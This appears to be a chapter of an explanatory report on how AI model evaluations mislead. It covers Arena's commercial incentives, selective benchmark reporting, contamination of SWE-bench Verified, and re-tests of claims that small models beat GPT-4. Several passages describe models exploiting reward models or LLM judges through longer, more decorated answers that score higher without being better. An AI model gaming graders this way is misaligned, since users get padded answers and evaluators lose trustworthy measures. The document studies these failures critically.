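The win rate more than doubled, giving the paper's headline gain of 112%. This gain would equal about 205 points on Arena's rating scale, and three-quarters of those points came with the first 30% of Arena data. Singh and colleagues consider the gain a conservative estimate because they did not tune the training.

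Arena objected that these numbers came from an LLM judge, not voters. That is a valid correction to the claim, because the experiment did not measure scores on Arena itself.

The flat MMLU scores are only weak evidence that the model's gains were specific to Arena. Fine-tuning on conversations rarely teaches a model much chemistry or law, so there is little reason to expect higher MMLU scores even if the model has become more helpful. Training on real users' questions should make a model better at answering such questions in general. To distinguish that improvement from adaptation to Arena's users, the researchers would have needed to test the model on chat prompts from another source. Singh and colleagues do give some reason to think that Arena's users are unusual. One released set of 33,000 prompts had dozens about *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer.

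### Selling evaluations to the companies being ranked

Arena's incentives have changed since this dispute. In September 2025 it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, and Felicis, one of Arena's investors, says the world's leading model developers use it. In January 2026 Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, The Decoder reported.

Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million by June, more than triple its December level. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, adds that this revenue depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring, as Arena's chief executive acknowledges. Because an annualised figure scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, it could fall quickly if a few large customers tested less.

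Arena therefore has a financial reason to keep big developers happy and to encourage them to test more. The more versions a company tests on the same population of voters, the better it can fit its models to their tastes. But Arena's business also depends on people trusting the votes. When it became a company, LMArena promised never to sacrifice trust or good science for commercial success. Even the audit did not accuse Arena of altering votes.

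The conflict is most likely to affect rules that require judgement, such as how many private tests to allow, which models to show most often and which adjustments to switch on by default. Arena's factuality scores are a mildly encouraging sign because they made several large developers look worse, although they were off by default at launch.

### An image model trained on five million votes

In October 2026, Arena announced second place for FLUX.2-dev, the image generator trained on 5 million of Arena's votes. This can only mean second among open models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists the trained model at 1202 points and several proprietary models well above that, including one from Google at 1261. In June, Arena (2026) had ranked an open model with 1204 points ninth overall, and in August a Microsoft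 model took second place overall, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

FLUX.2-dev started at 1133 points, and training added 69, give or take about 19. A 69-point gap means voters would prefer the trained version's image to the original's about 60% of the time. Ban and colleagues put only two trained versions of this model on the live ranking, so choosing the higher-scoring one could have added perhaps 4 of the 69 points by luck.

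Votes alone did not produce this gain. Ban and colleagues first trained a reward model on the votes and optimised FLUX.2-dev against it. The reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then got worse, as Gao and colleagues had found with chat models. Even the best checkpoint from that run was little or no better than the original model. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge, preferred its images 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 41.7%. Votes-only training made Ideogram 4, another open image model, much worse, and Gemini preferred the trained version just 26.6% of the time.

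The images drifted towards generic decoration and sometimes left out things the user had asked for. So Ban and colleagues added a checklist for each of 10,000 training prompts, in which a language model wrote about 18 yes-or-no questions on whether the image contained what the prompt requested. Where the user wanted the prompt followed strictly, further questions covered unwanted additions. With both kinds of question in the reward, Gemini's preference for the trained FLUX.2-dev rose to 64.2% and GPT-5.4's to 56.1%.

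In 205 failures that the researchers examined, the new model still often added garbled text or turned a requested illustration into something like a photograph. They trained another version, this time cancelling any positive reward from the vote model whenever a fault was detected. Averaging the parameters of the two versions produced the final model, which earned the 1202 points.

Most of the gain looks like real improvement. New voters, who did not know which model had made which picture, preferred the results, and much of the training rewarded images that contained what the user had asked for. Votes are also probably a better proxy for quality in pictures than in text, because a voter can take in a whole image in a few seconds but can read every word of a long answer and still miss an error.

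The training prompts, the votes and the final test all came from Arena, however, so a taste peculiar to Arena's visitors could account for part of the gain. Asking designers to use both versions in their own work would better test whether the new one is more useful. Arena's founders, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Stoica, co-wrote the paper. Ban and colleagues also ran each experiment with only one random seed.

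In the 2025 dispute, Arena had objected that no human votes supported the claim that its data could raise a model's score. Its own experiment has now raised a live score by 69 points with a recipe that included its votes and its visitors' prompts. This supports the audit's concern that access to the data is valuable, but not the 112% figure, which concerned a text model and an LLM judge. The win rate judged by Gemini also rose with the number of votes used to train the reward model, from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

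It is less clear how much of an advantage the votes give their owner. Ban and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with PickScore, a public reward model trained on other people's image preferences. The result scored slightly lower than the version trained on Arena's votes when Gemini was the judge (62.6% against 66.0%), but higher when GPT-5.4 was the judge (62.3% against 57.2%). With PickScore and only the 1,000 training prompts that Arena said it would release, the score with Gemini as judge was still 61.5%. By these automatic judges, a developer with no access to Arena's votes could get most of the improvement, provided it also wrote the checklists.

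## Surveys of benchmark choice in papers and product launches

A company could test many versions of a model on Arena and publish one score. It can get a similar advantage with a single model by running many benchmarks and reporting only those where the model does well. Readers may then overestimate the model even though every published score is accurate.

### Two headlines from one set of scores

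Suppose two models, A and B, get these scores out of 100 on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 72 | 61 |
| Following instructions | 80 | 75 |
| Summarising | 68 | 65 |
| Mathematics | 54 | 63 |
| Programming | 47 | 54 |
| Factual recall | 60 | 63 |

Models A and B both average 63.5 across the six benchmarks. A leads by 73.3 to 67.0 on the first three, and B leads by 60.0 to 53.7 on the last three. Each company can therefore announce a six-point lead without misreporting anything. Of the 20 ways to choose three benchmarks from the six, ten put A ahead and ten put B ahead.

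Reporting only selected datasets can make even a useless idea look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a public collection of datasets for classifying time series, which are measurements taken at successive moments. To show the danger, the researchers invented a method that deletes the first quarter of every series and compares what is left. It beat the baseline on all 20 datasets they chose to report, but results from the whole archive confirmed that deleting the data was a bad idea.

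### Rankings that change with the tests

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured how much the choice of tasks affects model rankings. They took about 55 language models with scores on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three.

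Dehghani and colleagues list the top models on five tasks from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs (unrelated to the voting site). Four different models lead the five tasks, and none of them has the best overall score. The model that does came second on one task and outside the top three on the other four.

Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design, so small differences between tasks could easily reorder them. A model much better than its rivals would be harder to displace. But papers often report small improvements on an existing design, and those claims depend most on the choice of tests.

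In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) asked how many methods a researcher could present as the best by choosing which datasets to report. They ran 13 methods, from simple statistical rules to neural networks, on varied standard datasets. For each method, they then looked for the selection of datasets that ranked it highest.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
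|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| 4 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| 6 | – | 10 of 13 (77%) |

Time series forecasting studies typically use three to six datasets. There are more than 700 ways to choose four from the collection Roque and colleagues tested, and one favourable combination is enough to make a method look best. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a researcher could have presented Informer as the winner by selecting five datasets, or TCN by selecting six. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

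These figures show what selective reporting could achieve, not how often it happens. Roque and colleagues also count accidental choices of unrepresentative data as "cherry-picking", so their term doesn't imply dishonesty.

### Everyone using the same few datasets

Reviewers ask for results on well-known tests, which limits researchers' freedom to choose their own. Dehghani and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. A shared test makes it harder for each researcher to pick one that flatters their model, but it also makes the whole field optimise for the same proxy. Seven of GLUE's nine tasks compare two pieces of text, which favours models that can process the pieces together. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that a different but equally sensible set of tasks might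 have encouraged other designs.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this concentration using Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 kinds of task between 2015 and 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for inequality of income:

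Gini = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use per dataset)

The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. A task with four datasets would have this value if one accounted for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each. After controlling for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years.

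Researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose. Across the whole catalogue, datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

The evidence is weaker for language research, the field that produced chat models. Concentration grew more slowly there, and whether any growth appeared depended on the details of the statistical model. The data end in 2020, before chat models became mass-market products. Since then researchers have published hundreds of new language benchmarks, so developers have many more to choose from.

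### What new benchmarks measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. A small language model screened out articles that did not introduce a relevant test, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445.

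| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned abilities that experts define in different ways or can't clearly define, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. This is partly a problem with the subject rather than the benchmarks, since nobody could write a definition of harmlessness that everyone accepts. But two tests with the same word in their titles may therefore measure different things, and a company can report whichever suits it.

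The lack of statistics is harder to excuse. A score of 80 out of 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight points, so a three-point win could easily be chance. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims to have the best model, also describes careful reporting as rare. Its exceptions include Arena and FEV-Bench, a forecasting benchmark whose confidence intervals show that gaps between the top models are often too small to tell them apart.

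Some tests also cover an unrepresentative part of an ability. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate because two experts who reviewed the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers articles that introduced benchmarks, not the later papers and announcements that used them, which can present a misleading selection of benchmarks even if each one is well designed.

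### Arena rank as launch material

In *Gaming the Arena*, Hind (2025) studies LMArena and argues that a desire for attention, both inside and outside the AI community, drives the rise of such rankings. Hind calls developers' attempts to win attention this way "arena gaming". A high rank is useful in a product launch because readers can understand first place without knowing what the test involved.

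Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led Arena when it appeared in March 2025, with 1437 points against 1406 for the next model. That 31-point lead meant that voters would prefer it to the runner-up about 54% of the time. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, the model also beat a group of leading rivals on seven of 12 benchmarks. It did not lead on the other five, which its first place on Arena could not show.

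On 6 May Google released an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro for developers and advertised the model's first place on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web applications built by models. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro (I/O Edition) with coding upgrades* reported that the company particularly stressed a 147-point lead over the previous leader. On LiveCodeBench, a test of writing code, the model had improved from 70.4% to 75.6%.

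Two weeks later, Google's chief executive opened the company's annual developer conference with Arena scores. In the published version of the speech, *Google I/O 2025*, Pichai (2025) calls Elo scores "a measure of progress" and reports a gain of more than 300 points since the first Gemini Pro. He adds that Gemini 2.5 Pro "sweeps the LMArena leaderboard in all categories". He mentions "key benchmarks" but names no other test of model quality. By Arena's formula, a 300-point gain means that voters would prefer the newer model about 85% of the time.

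The next version gained 24 points, enough to win about 53% of votes against its predecessor. Google also said in that announcement that it had improved the model's style and structure, with "better-formatted responses". Voters tend to reward formatting, so the formatting changes may account for some of the gain.

Other evidence suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model. The June announcement also cited strong results in programming, mathematics and science, and Arena's later audit found the 2.5 series to be the most factual Gemini models. But when Scale adjusted its ranking for response length, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth. Its lead depended partly on how much it wrote, which a listener who heard only about Arena would not have known.

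### Why OpenAI stopped reporting a coding score

Companies also change which tests they report as benchmarks age. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable version of an existing benchmark. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of model launches.

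In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the benchmark's tests reject correct answers. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would fail.

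That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible to solve without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The flaw rate among the remaining 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a good model had difficulty solving.

The second reason is *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen test problems or their solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a later release of the software. Contamination can occur without cheating, because the solutions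 are public and developers train on public code.

OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Its evidence shows that contamination exists and probably raises scores, but OpenAI does not estimate by how much. A company might also abandon a test because a rival is winning, so it matters that OpenAI published examples of contamination, including some from its own model. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI moved to SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination and no model could recite a complete solution.

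SWE-bench Verified was useful before it became a standard target, and OpenAI says it gave a strong signal of progress after its release. Dropping a benchmark that no longer measures progress well can make the published record more accurate, although it also makes new models harder to compare with old ones.

### The case for cheap shared tests

Without shared benchmarks, every developer could invent a test on which its own model scores best. Koch and colleagues note that a common dataset lets a small laboratory compete without paying to build one, and helps researchers quickly agree whether a new method is better. They consider some concentration on particular benchmarks healthy, because a community has to use a benchmark heavily to learn whether it is good. Dehghani and colleagues, despite their criticisms, credit shared benchmarks with "incredible progress".

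Reusing the same test questions has also done less damage than theory allows. Researchers who keep adjusting models after seeing their results could end up fitting those particular questions, but Dehghani and colleagues cite studies that built fresh test sets or analysed old competitions and found little of this. Those studies concerned older machine-learning tasks, however, and fitting a model to a test in this way is different from training it on the answers.

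A narrow test can track a broader score fairly well. Dehghani and colleagues compared 32 image models on 19 visual tasks and found that the ranking on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking. On the measure they used, this means a typical task put about 80% of pairs of models in the same order as the full set. But some tasks had a negative correlation, so a single test chosen at random could put most pairs in the opposite order.

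Running only part of a benchmark can also save money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares ways of selecting tasks from eight tests of AI agents. One method used past results to find a subset that reproduced the full ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 on Terminal-Bench. It could do much worse when the agents being tested changed, falling to 0.48 on a scientific coding benchmark. A subset that works well for the agents used to select it can therefore be a poor proxy for the next generation. Choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty was generally more dependable.

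### Results that nobody publishes

Roque and colleagues could count the possible selections because they had every method's result on every dataset. Someone surveying papers or launch announcements has only the results that developers published. If a model is exactly as good as its rival and each of 12 benchmarks is like a coin toss between them, the model has a 93% chance of winning at least four. If the company announced only four wins, readers could not tell whether it had run 12 tests or only those four.

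A missing benchmark doesn't prove a bad result either. The developer may have found the test too expensive or irrelevant to its customers, or may distrust it, as OpenAI came to distrust SWE-bench Verified. Auditors could count Meta's private models on Arena because they had appeared in public battles, but a benchmark run inside a company leaves no public record. As the UCR researchers point out, a subset is fair if the researcher chose it before seeing any results, and an outsider has almost no way to know whether that happened. But outsiders can run the missing tests themselves when the model is available.

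## Claims that small models beat GPT-4, and what re-tests found

After Meta released its first LLaMA models in early 2023, many groups fine-tuned them on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) built their own imitation models and ran tests that the earlier groups had mostly skipped.

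### Copying ChatGPT's style

The Berkeley group trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, including many conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that the imitation model usually won. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

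The results looked very different on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | Before training | Trained on ChatGPT conversations | Trained on short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on conversations taught the models to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

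The lower scores on Natural Questions may exaggerate the damage. The test gives credit only for an exact match, so a model that has learned to reply in paragraphs can lose marks for correct answers. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the format of such tests. The lack of any gain is better established, because it also appeared on tests of academic knowledge and programming. Imitation could work when its aim was narrow. Training on 6,000 examples of short questions and answers raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score most of the way to ChatGPT's, as the last column of the table shows.

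The imitation models also followed instructions better than plain LLaMA and were less toxic, so the crowd workers were right to see an improvement. But the workers could not tell how little the models' knowledge had changed.

### A model that marked its own answers

By January 2024, the goal had moved from matching ChatGPT to beating versions of GPT-4. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three scores out of five. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, and training on these pairs with DPO produced the model for the next round. The researchers, from Meta and New York University, hoped that the model would improve as a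 judge as well as a writer, so that human labels would no longer limit it.

After the third stage, the model won 20.44% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge. GPT-4's June 2023 version had scored 15.76% against the same opponent, and the abstract lists it among the systems outperformed. But the new model still lost about four in five of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and nobody had compared it directly with the June GPT-4. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 22.07%, so the gap between the two GPT-4 versions was larger than the new model's lead over the June one.

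| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

Answers more than doubled in length, and AlpacaEval did not yet correct for length. The three scores at the bottom of the table fell slightly at each stage, while MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed at 69. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on these benchmarks as roughly similar to the baselines and say some decline was to be expected because the training prompts had little to do with such tasks.

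The researchers also checked GPT-4's verdicts by hand. For 50 prompts, three of them at a time compared the model's answers blind with those of a version that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Versions from later training stages won by larger margins. This is reasonable evidence that the training improved the answers, although the raters had a stake in the result. It doesn't show how the model compares with GPT-4, because GPT-4's answers were not included.

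In the paper's limitations section, Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary, note that response length may have influenced the scores, and say that using language models for both training and evaluation needs deeper analysis. They had not investigated whether the model was exploiting its own grading.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) re-tests the original method as a baseline for a modified version, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval's estimate for answers of equal length, went from 2.99% before self-rewarding to 3.93%, then 2.74% and 2.57%. With 805 questions, all of these differences could be chance, so the safest reading is that the method had no measurable effect on this model. The re-test is limited because a 3-billion-parameter model is a much weaker judge than a 70-billion-parameter one, and researchers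 promoting a rival method have little reason to tune the original carefully.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Three months later a team at Microsoft Research made a stronger claim for a much smaller model. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), began with a limitation of the Bradley–Terry formula. If every answer has a single score, preferences can't run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Real judges sometimes do prefer answers in a circle. DNO therefore defines an answer's reward as its chance of beating a fresh answer from the model being trained:

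reward of y = average probability that the judge prefers y to the current model's answer

Training on this reward aims for a Nash equilibrium, here a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. Rosset and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to such a model on average. However, the judge that supplies the preferences decides which model wins, so the theorem guarantees success only on the proxy. If the judge overrates long answers, the equilibrium model will favour them too.

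The practical version runs DPO in repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a sixth and scores all six on a six-point scale. The preferred answer in a training pair must score at least five, and the rejected answer must normally score at least two points lower. DPO on these pairs and some from earlier rounds produces the next model.

Rosset and colleagues trained Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, in six rounds, each with about 100,000 new prompts. GPT-4 Turbo supplied example answers and labels during training. AlpacaEval then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

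| | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, raw | Length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5, one pass of fine-tuning (starting point) | 10.8% | 7.0% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Orca-2.5, three passes | 15.9% | 8.2% | 1,058 | 7.13 |
| DNO, round 2 | 14.6% | 16.9% | 2,782 | 7.42 |
| DNO, round 4 | 22.9% | 29.1% | 3,033 | 7.24 |
| DNO, round 6 | 33.1% | 34.4% | 2,683 | 6.97 |

The abstract reports a win rate of 33% "even after controlling for response length", a gain of 26 points from 7%, but the 7% is the raw figure. A table caption in the paper gives the like-for-like gains, which are 27 points raw and 22 length-controlled. Measured from the version of Orca-2.5 with two further passes of ordinary fine-tuning, the gain was 17 points. That is still a big improvement, and length alone can't easily explain it, since the answers got shorter between rounds 4 and 6 while the win rate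 rose.

The model's score on MT-Bench, which also used GPT-4 as judge, peaked in round 2 and ended below that of Orca-2.5 after three passes of fine-tuning. Rosset and colleagues put more trust in AlpacaEval because it has ten times as many questions. That is a reasonable point about noise, but the MT-Bench results still do not support the large gain on AlpacaEval.

The researchers ran their other benchmarks on a smaller version of the experiment, with three rounds and about 60,000 prompts in total. The average score over six tests rose from 65.2 to 67.5, mostly because of a gain on a test of common misconceptions, but the GSM8K score fell from 63.5 to 54.2. The researchers wrote in the paper's caption that they "do not expect" a decrease on these tasks. GSM8K has more than a thousand questions, so a drop of nine points is well beyond chance.

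The researchers were most openly uncomfortable with length. In the smaller run, the average length of the model's sampled answers rose from 162 words to 671 after one round, then fell to 361. The researchers used the word "exploding" in a heading about lengths, described the jump as computation wasted on a spurious signal, and wished for better ways to control it. Asked when the Earth will run out of fresh water, the starting model wrote one paragraph saying that it won't. After a round of DNO, the answer had a summary, a conclusion, a reference list and four notes about its own limitations. It also mentioned that many regions already lack water, which the first answer had barely touched on.

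GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, was instructed to give the sixth point only to answers without unnecessary wordiness. Even so, its average score for the model's answers rose from 3.5 to 4.6 as they became four times as long. The average rose again, to 5.3, when the answers became shorter, so length alone does not explain the scores.

### An independent run of the same method

In November 2026, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues published *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, which reports what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of DNO. They ran the experiments in 2024, while working at the chip-design software company Synopsys. They replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o in all its roles, and in one variation they used a larger Llama model to rate the answers instead.

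| | Win rate against GPT-4o, length-controlled | Raw | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| After DNO, GPT-4o rating | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| After DNO, Llama 3.1 70B rating | 40.1% | 47.5% | 3,185 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| After DNO, GPT-4o rating | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |

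The gains on AlpacaEval were therefore real in the sense that other people could reproduce them. Tsai and colleagues even reproduced the surprising result of an 8-billion-parameter model scoring above the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. They do not conclude from this that the smaller model is better. They point out that a different training method had already put a Llama 8B model above a 70B one on the public AlpacaEval table, so the result is not evidence of a better algorithm either.

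Changing the rater from GPT-4o to Llama 70B removed 38% of the length-controlled gain for the Llama model. GPT-4o may rate answers more accurately, or it may, as the leakage experiments would suggest, favour a model that learned its preferences when it acts as judge. These runs can't distinguish between these explanations because GPT-4o was the judge throughout. Mistral's answers grew to more than five times their original length, and nobody has checked whether AlpacaEval's length correction works for answers that long.

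Small choices also changed the results a good deal. Win rates differed by 5 to 10 points between two learning rates. Three versions of DNO on the same Llama model, with the same rater and nominally the same settings for choosing pairs, scored 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%, the last with a cap on training steps. Ordinary DPO on existing data scored 37.0%, so DNO's lead ranged from less than one point to about 8, depending on the version. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, and advise against reading much into differences of a few points.

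The re-test does not settle whether the tuned 8B model was better than the 70B one at anything except producing answers that GPT-4o rates highly. It included no mathematics or knowledge benchmarks, no judge from outside the GPT family and no human raters, and the paper lists all of these as gaps.

Lambert objects to such headlines on the grounds that small models can't robustly beat the best large models of the same period. Later small models could still overtake an old GPT-4. In Tsai's tests, the *original* Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, won 62% of comparisons with the June 2023 GPT-4, or about 50% after length correction. Within months, an ordinary release could reach a score that had made headlines for DNO's 7-billion-parameter model.

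### Where the Qwen remark came from

The Qwen team remarked that DPO raised human preference scores but lowered benchmark scores. Lambert, in his book, attributes this remark to the original Qwen models and cites the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). But the same words appeared in the model card for Qwen1.5, a later series, so they describe those models instead.

The evidence is an edit to that card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The user JustinLin610 deleted the remark and the sentence after it, a promise to "fix both problems" in the very near future, and gave no reason in the edit. The team may have solved the problem, or may have preferred to leave the remark out. Lambert had quoted the remark in a 2024 newsletter, Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, without naming a report, so the wrong citation was probably added when the newsletter became a chapter.

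The correction matters because the remark is often treated as stronger evidence than it is. It included no figures and did not name the benchmarks. Qwen's launch announcement for the same models promoted substantial improvements in alignment with human preferences, which is consistent with the first half of the remark but does not address the second.

Tülu 3 avoided this damage, and more recent figures suggest that it is usually small. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports benchmark scores for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters before and after preference training on several public datasets. On nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, most scores stayed level or rose slightly. The largest gain was under four points and the largest loss under three. The damage was also uneven in the 2024 papers. Under DNO, for example, GSM8K fell sharply while other scores rose. Lambert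 guessed in the newsletter that the data caused most of the trouble.

### Two models that avoided the trap

Starling Beta, an open model, climbed ten places on Arena with longer answers. Its developers had started from OpenChat, another organisation's chat model, and applied classic RLHF with a reward model trained on rankings of several answers at once. Arena's rankings come from the votes of strangers, who are a more independent check than the language model that labelled the training data. But those voters also like long answers, and the ranking did not adjust for length at the time. The rise is therefore consistent with Lambert's view that the extra length helped readers, but does not prove it.

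Olmo 3, a 2025 open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a clearer case because its developers chose between two kinds of score. Some checkpoints (versions saved during training) did better on chat benchmarks with an LLM judge, but according to Lambert, the developers preferred one with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

This choice meant giving up a better headline chat result, but it shows how a developer can use an LLM judge without relying on it alone. Picking the checkpoint with the highest judge score would select for whatever the judge overrates. Requiring good results on tests with known answers limits that, because padding an answer can raise its judge score but doesn't help solve a mathematics problem. Mathematics and coding tests are proxies too, and a user who wants a pleasant conversation might have preferred one of the rejected checkpoints.

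### Claims based on checkable answers

Since then, much of the training that developers advertise has moved to problems with checkable answers. A program that compares a final number with the correct one isn't affected by bold headings or a confident tone, which removes the main way models won narrowly in the 2024 papers. But checkable answers alone don't make a claimed improvement trustworthy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examines the remaining pitfalls and how to make such results reproducible.

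Scores on small tests can mislead because they vary so much by chance. The AIME mathematics exam has only 30 questions a year. A model with an even chance of solving each one would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. A researcher who ran it ten times and reported the best run would get about 64% on average, even if every answer were marked correctly. Averaging the ten runs instead would reduce the standard deviation to about 3 points.

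A weak baseline can inflate a gain just as easily, whoever marks the answers, as the 2024 papers illustrate. DNO's improvement shrank from 22 points to 17 when the comparison was a better-trained Orca. Two of the rival methods that Tsai and colleagues ran finished below the model they started from. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion about those methods, but a less careful paper could have presented them as beaten competitors. The same problem can arise in mathematics if researchers test the original model with an unsuitable prompt or cut off its answers too early. The final score would then be accurate, but much of the gain would come from letting the model answer properly.

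Contamination is a third weakness, and it was one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Narrow wins therefore still occur on benchmarks with checkable answers, but only repeated runs with strong baselines can show what share of recent reasoning gains they account for.

### Incentives without bad intentions

Lambert blames the inflated claims of 2023 and 2024 on academic incentives combined with enormous public interest in the technology. Gudibande and colleagues document that interest, describing how claims of near-parity with ChatGPT spread through the technology industry until many people believed that the leading companies would soon have no advantage. But "academic" is too narrow, because companies made such claims too. Everyone who wrote the DNO paper worked at Microsoft, most of the Self-Rewarding team was at Meta, and Lambert lists models from Snorkel AI and Contextual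 AI with scores he considers too good to be true.

The papers don't support an accusation of dishonesty. Rosset and colleagues reported the GSM8K decline, the flat MT-Bench scores and the length problem, and most of the criticism of their headline claim relies on their own tables. But the papers put the win rates in the abstracts and opening figures, and the drawbacks further back. One can only guess whether the researchers did this to attract attention or because they considered AlpacaEval the best test available.

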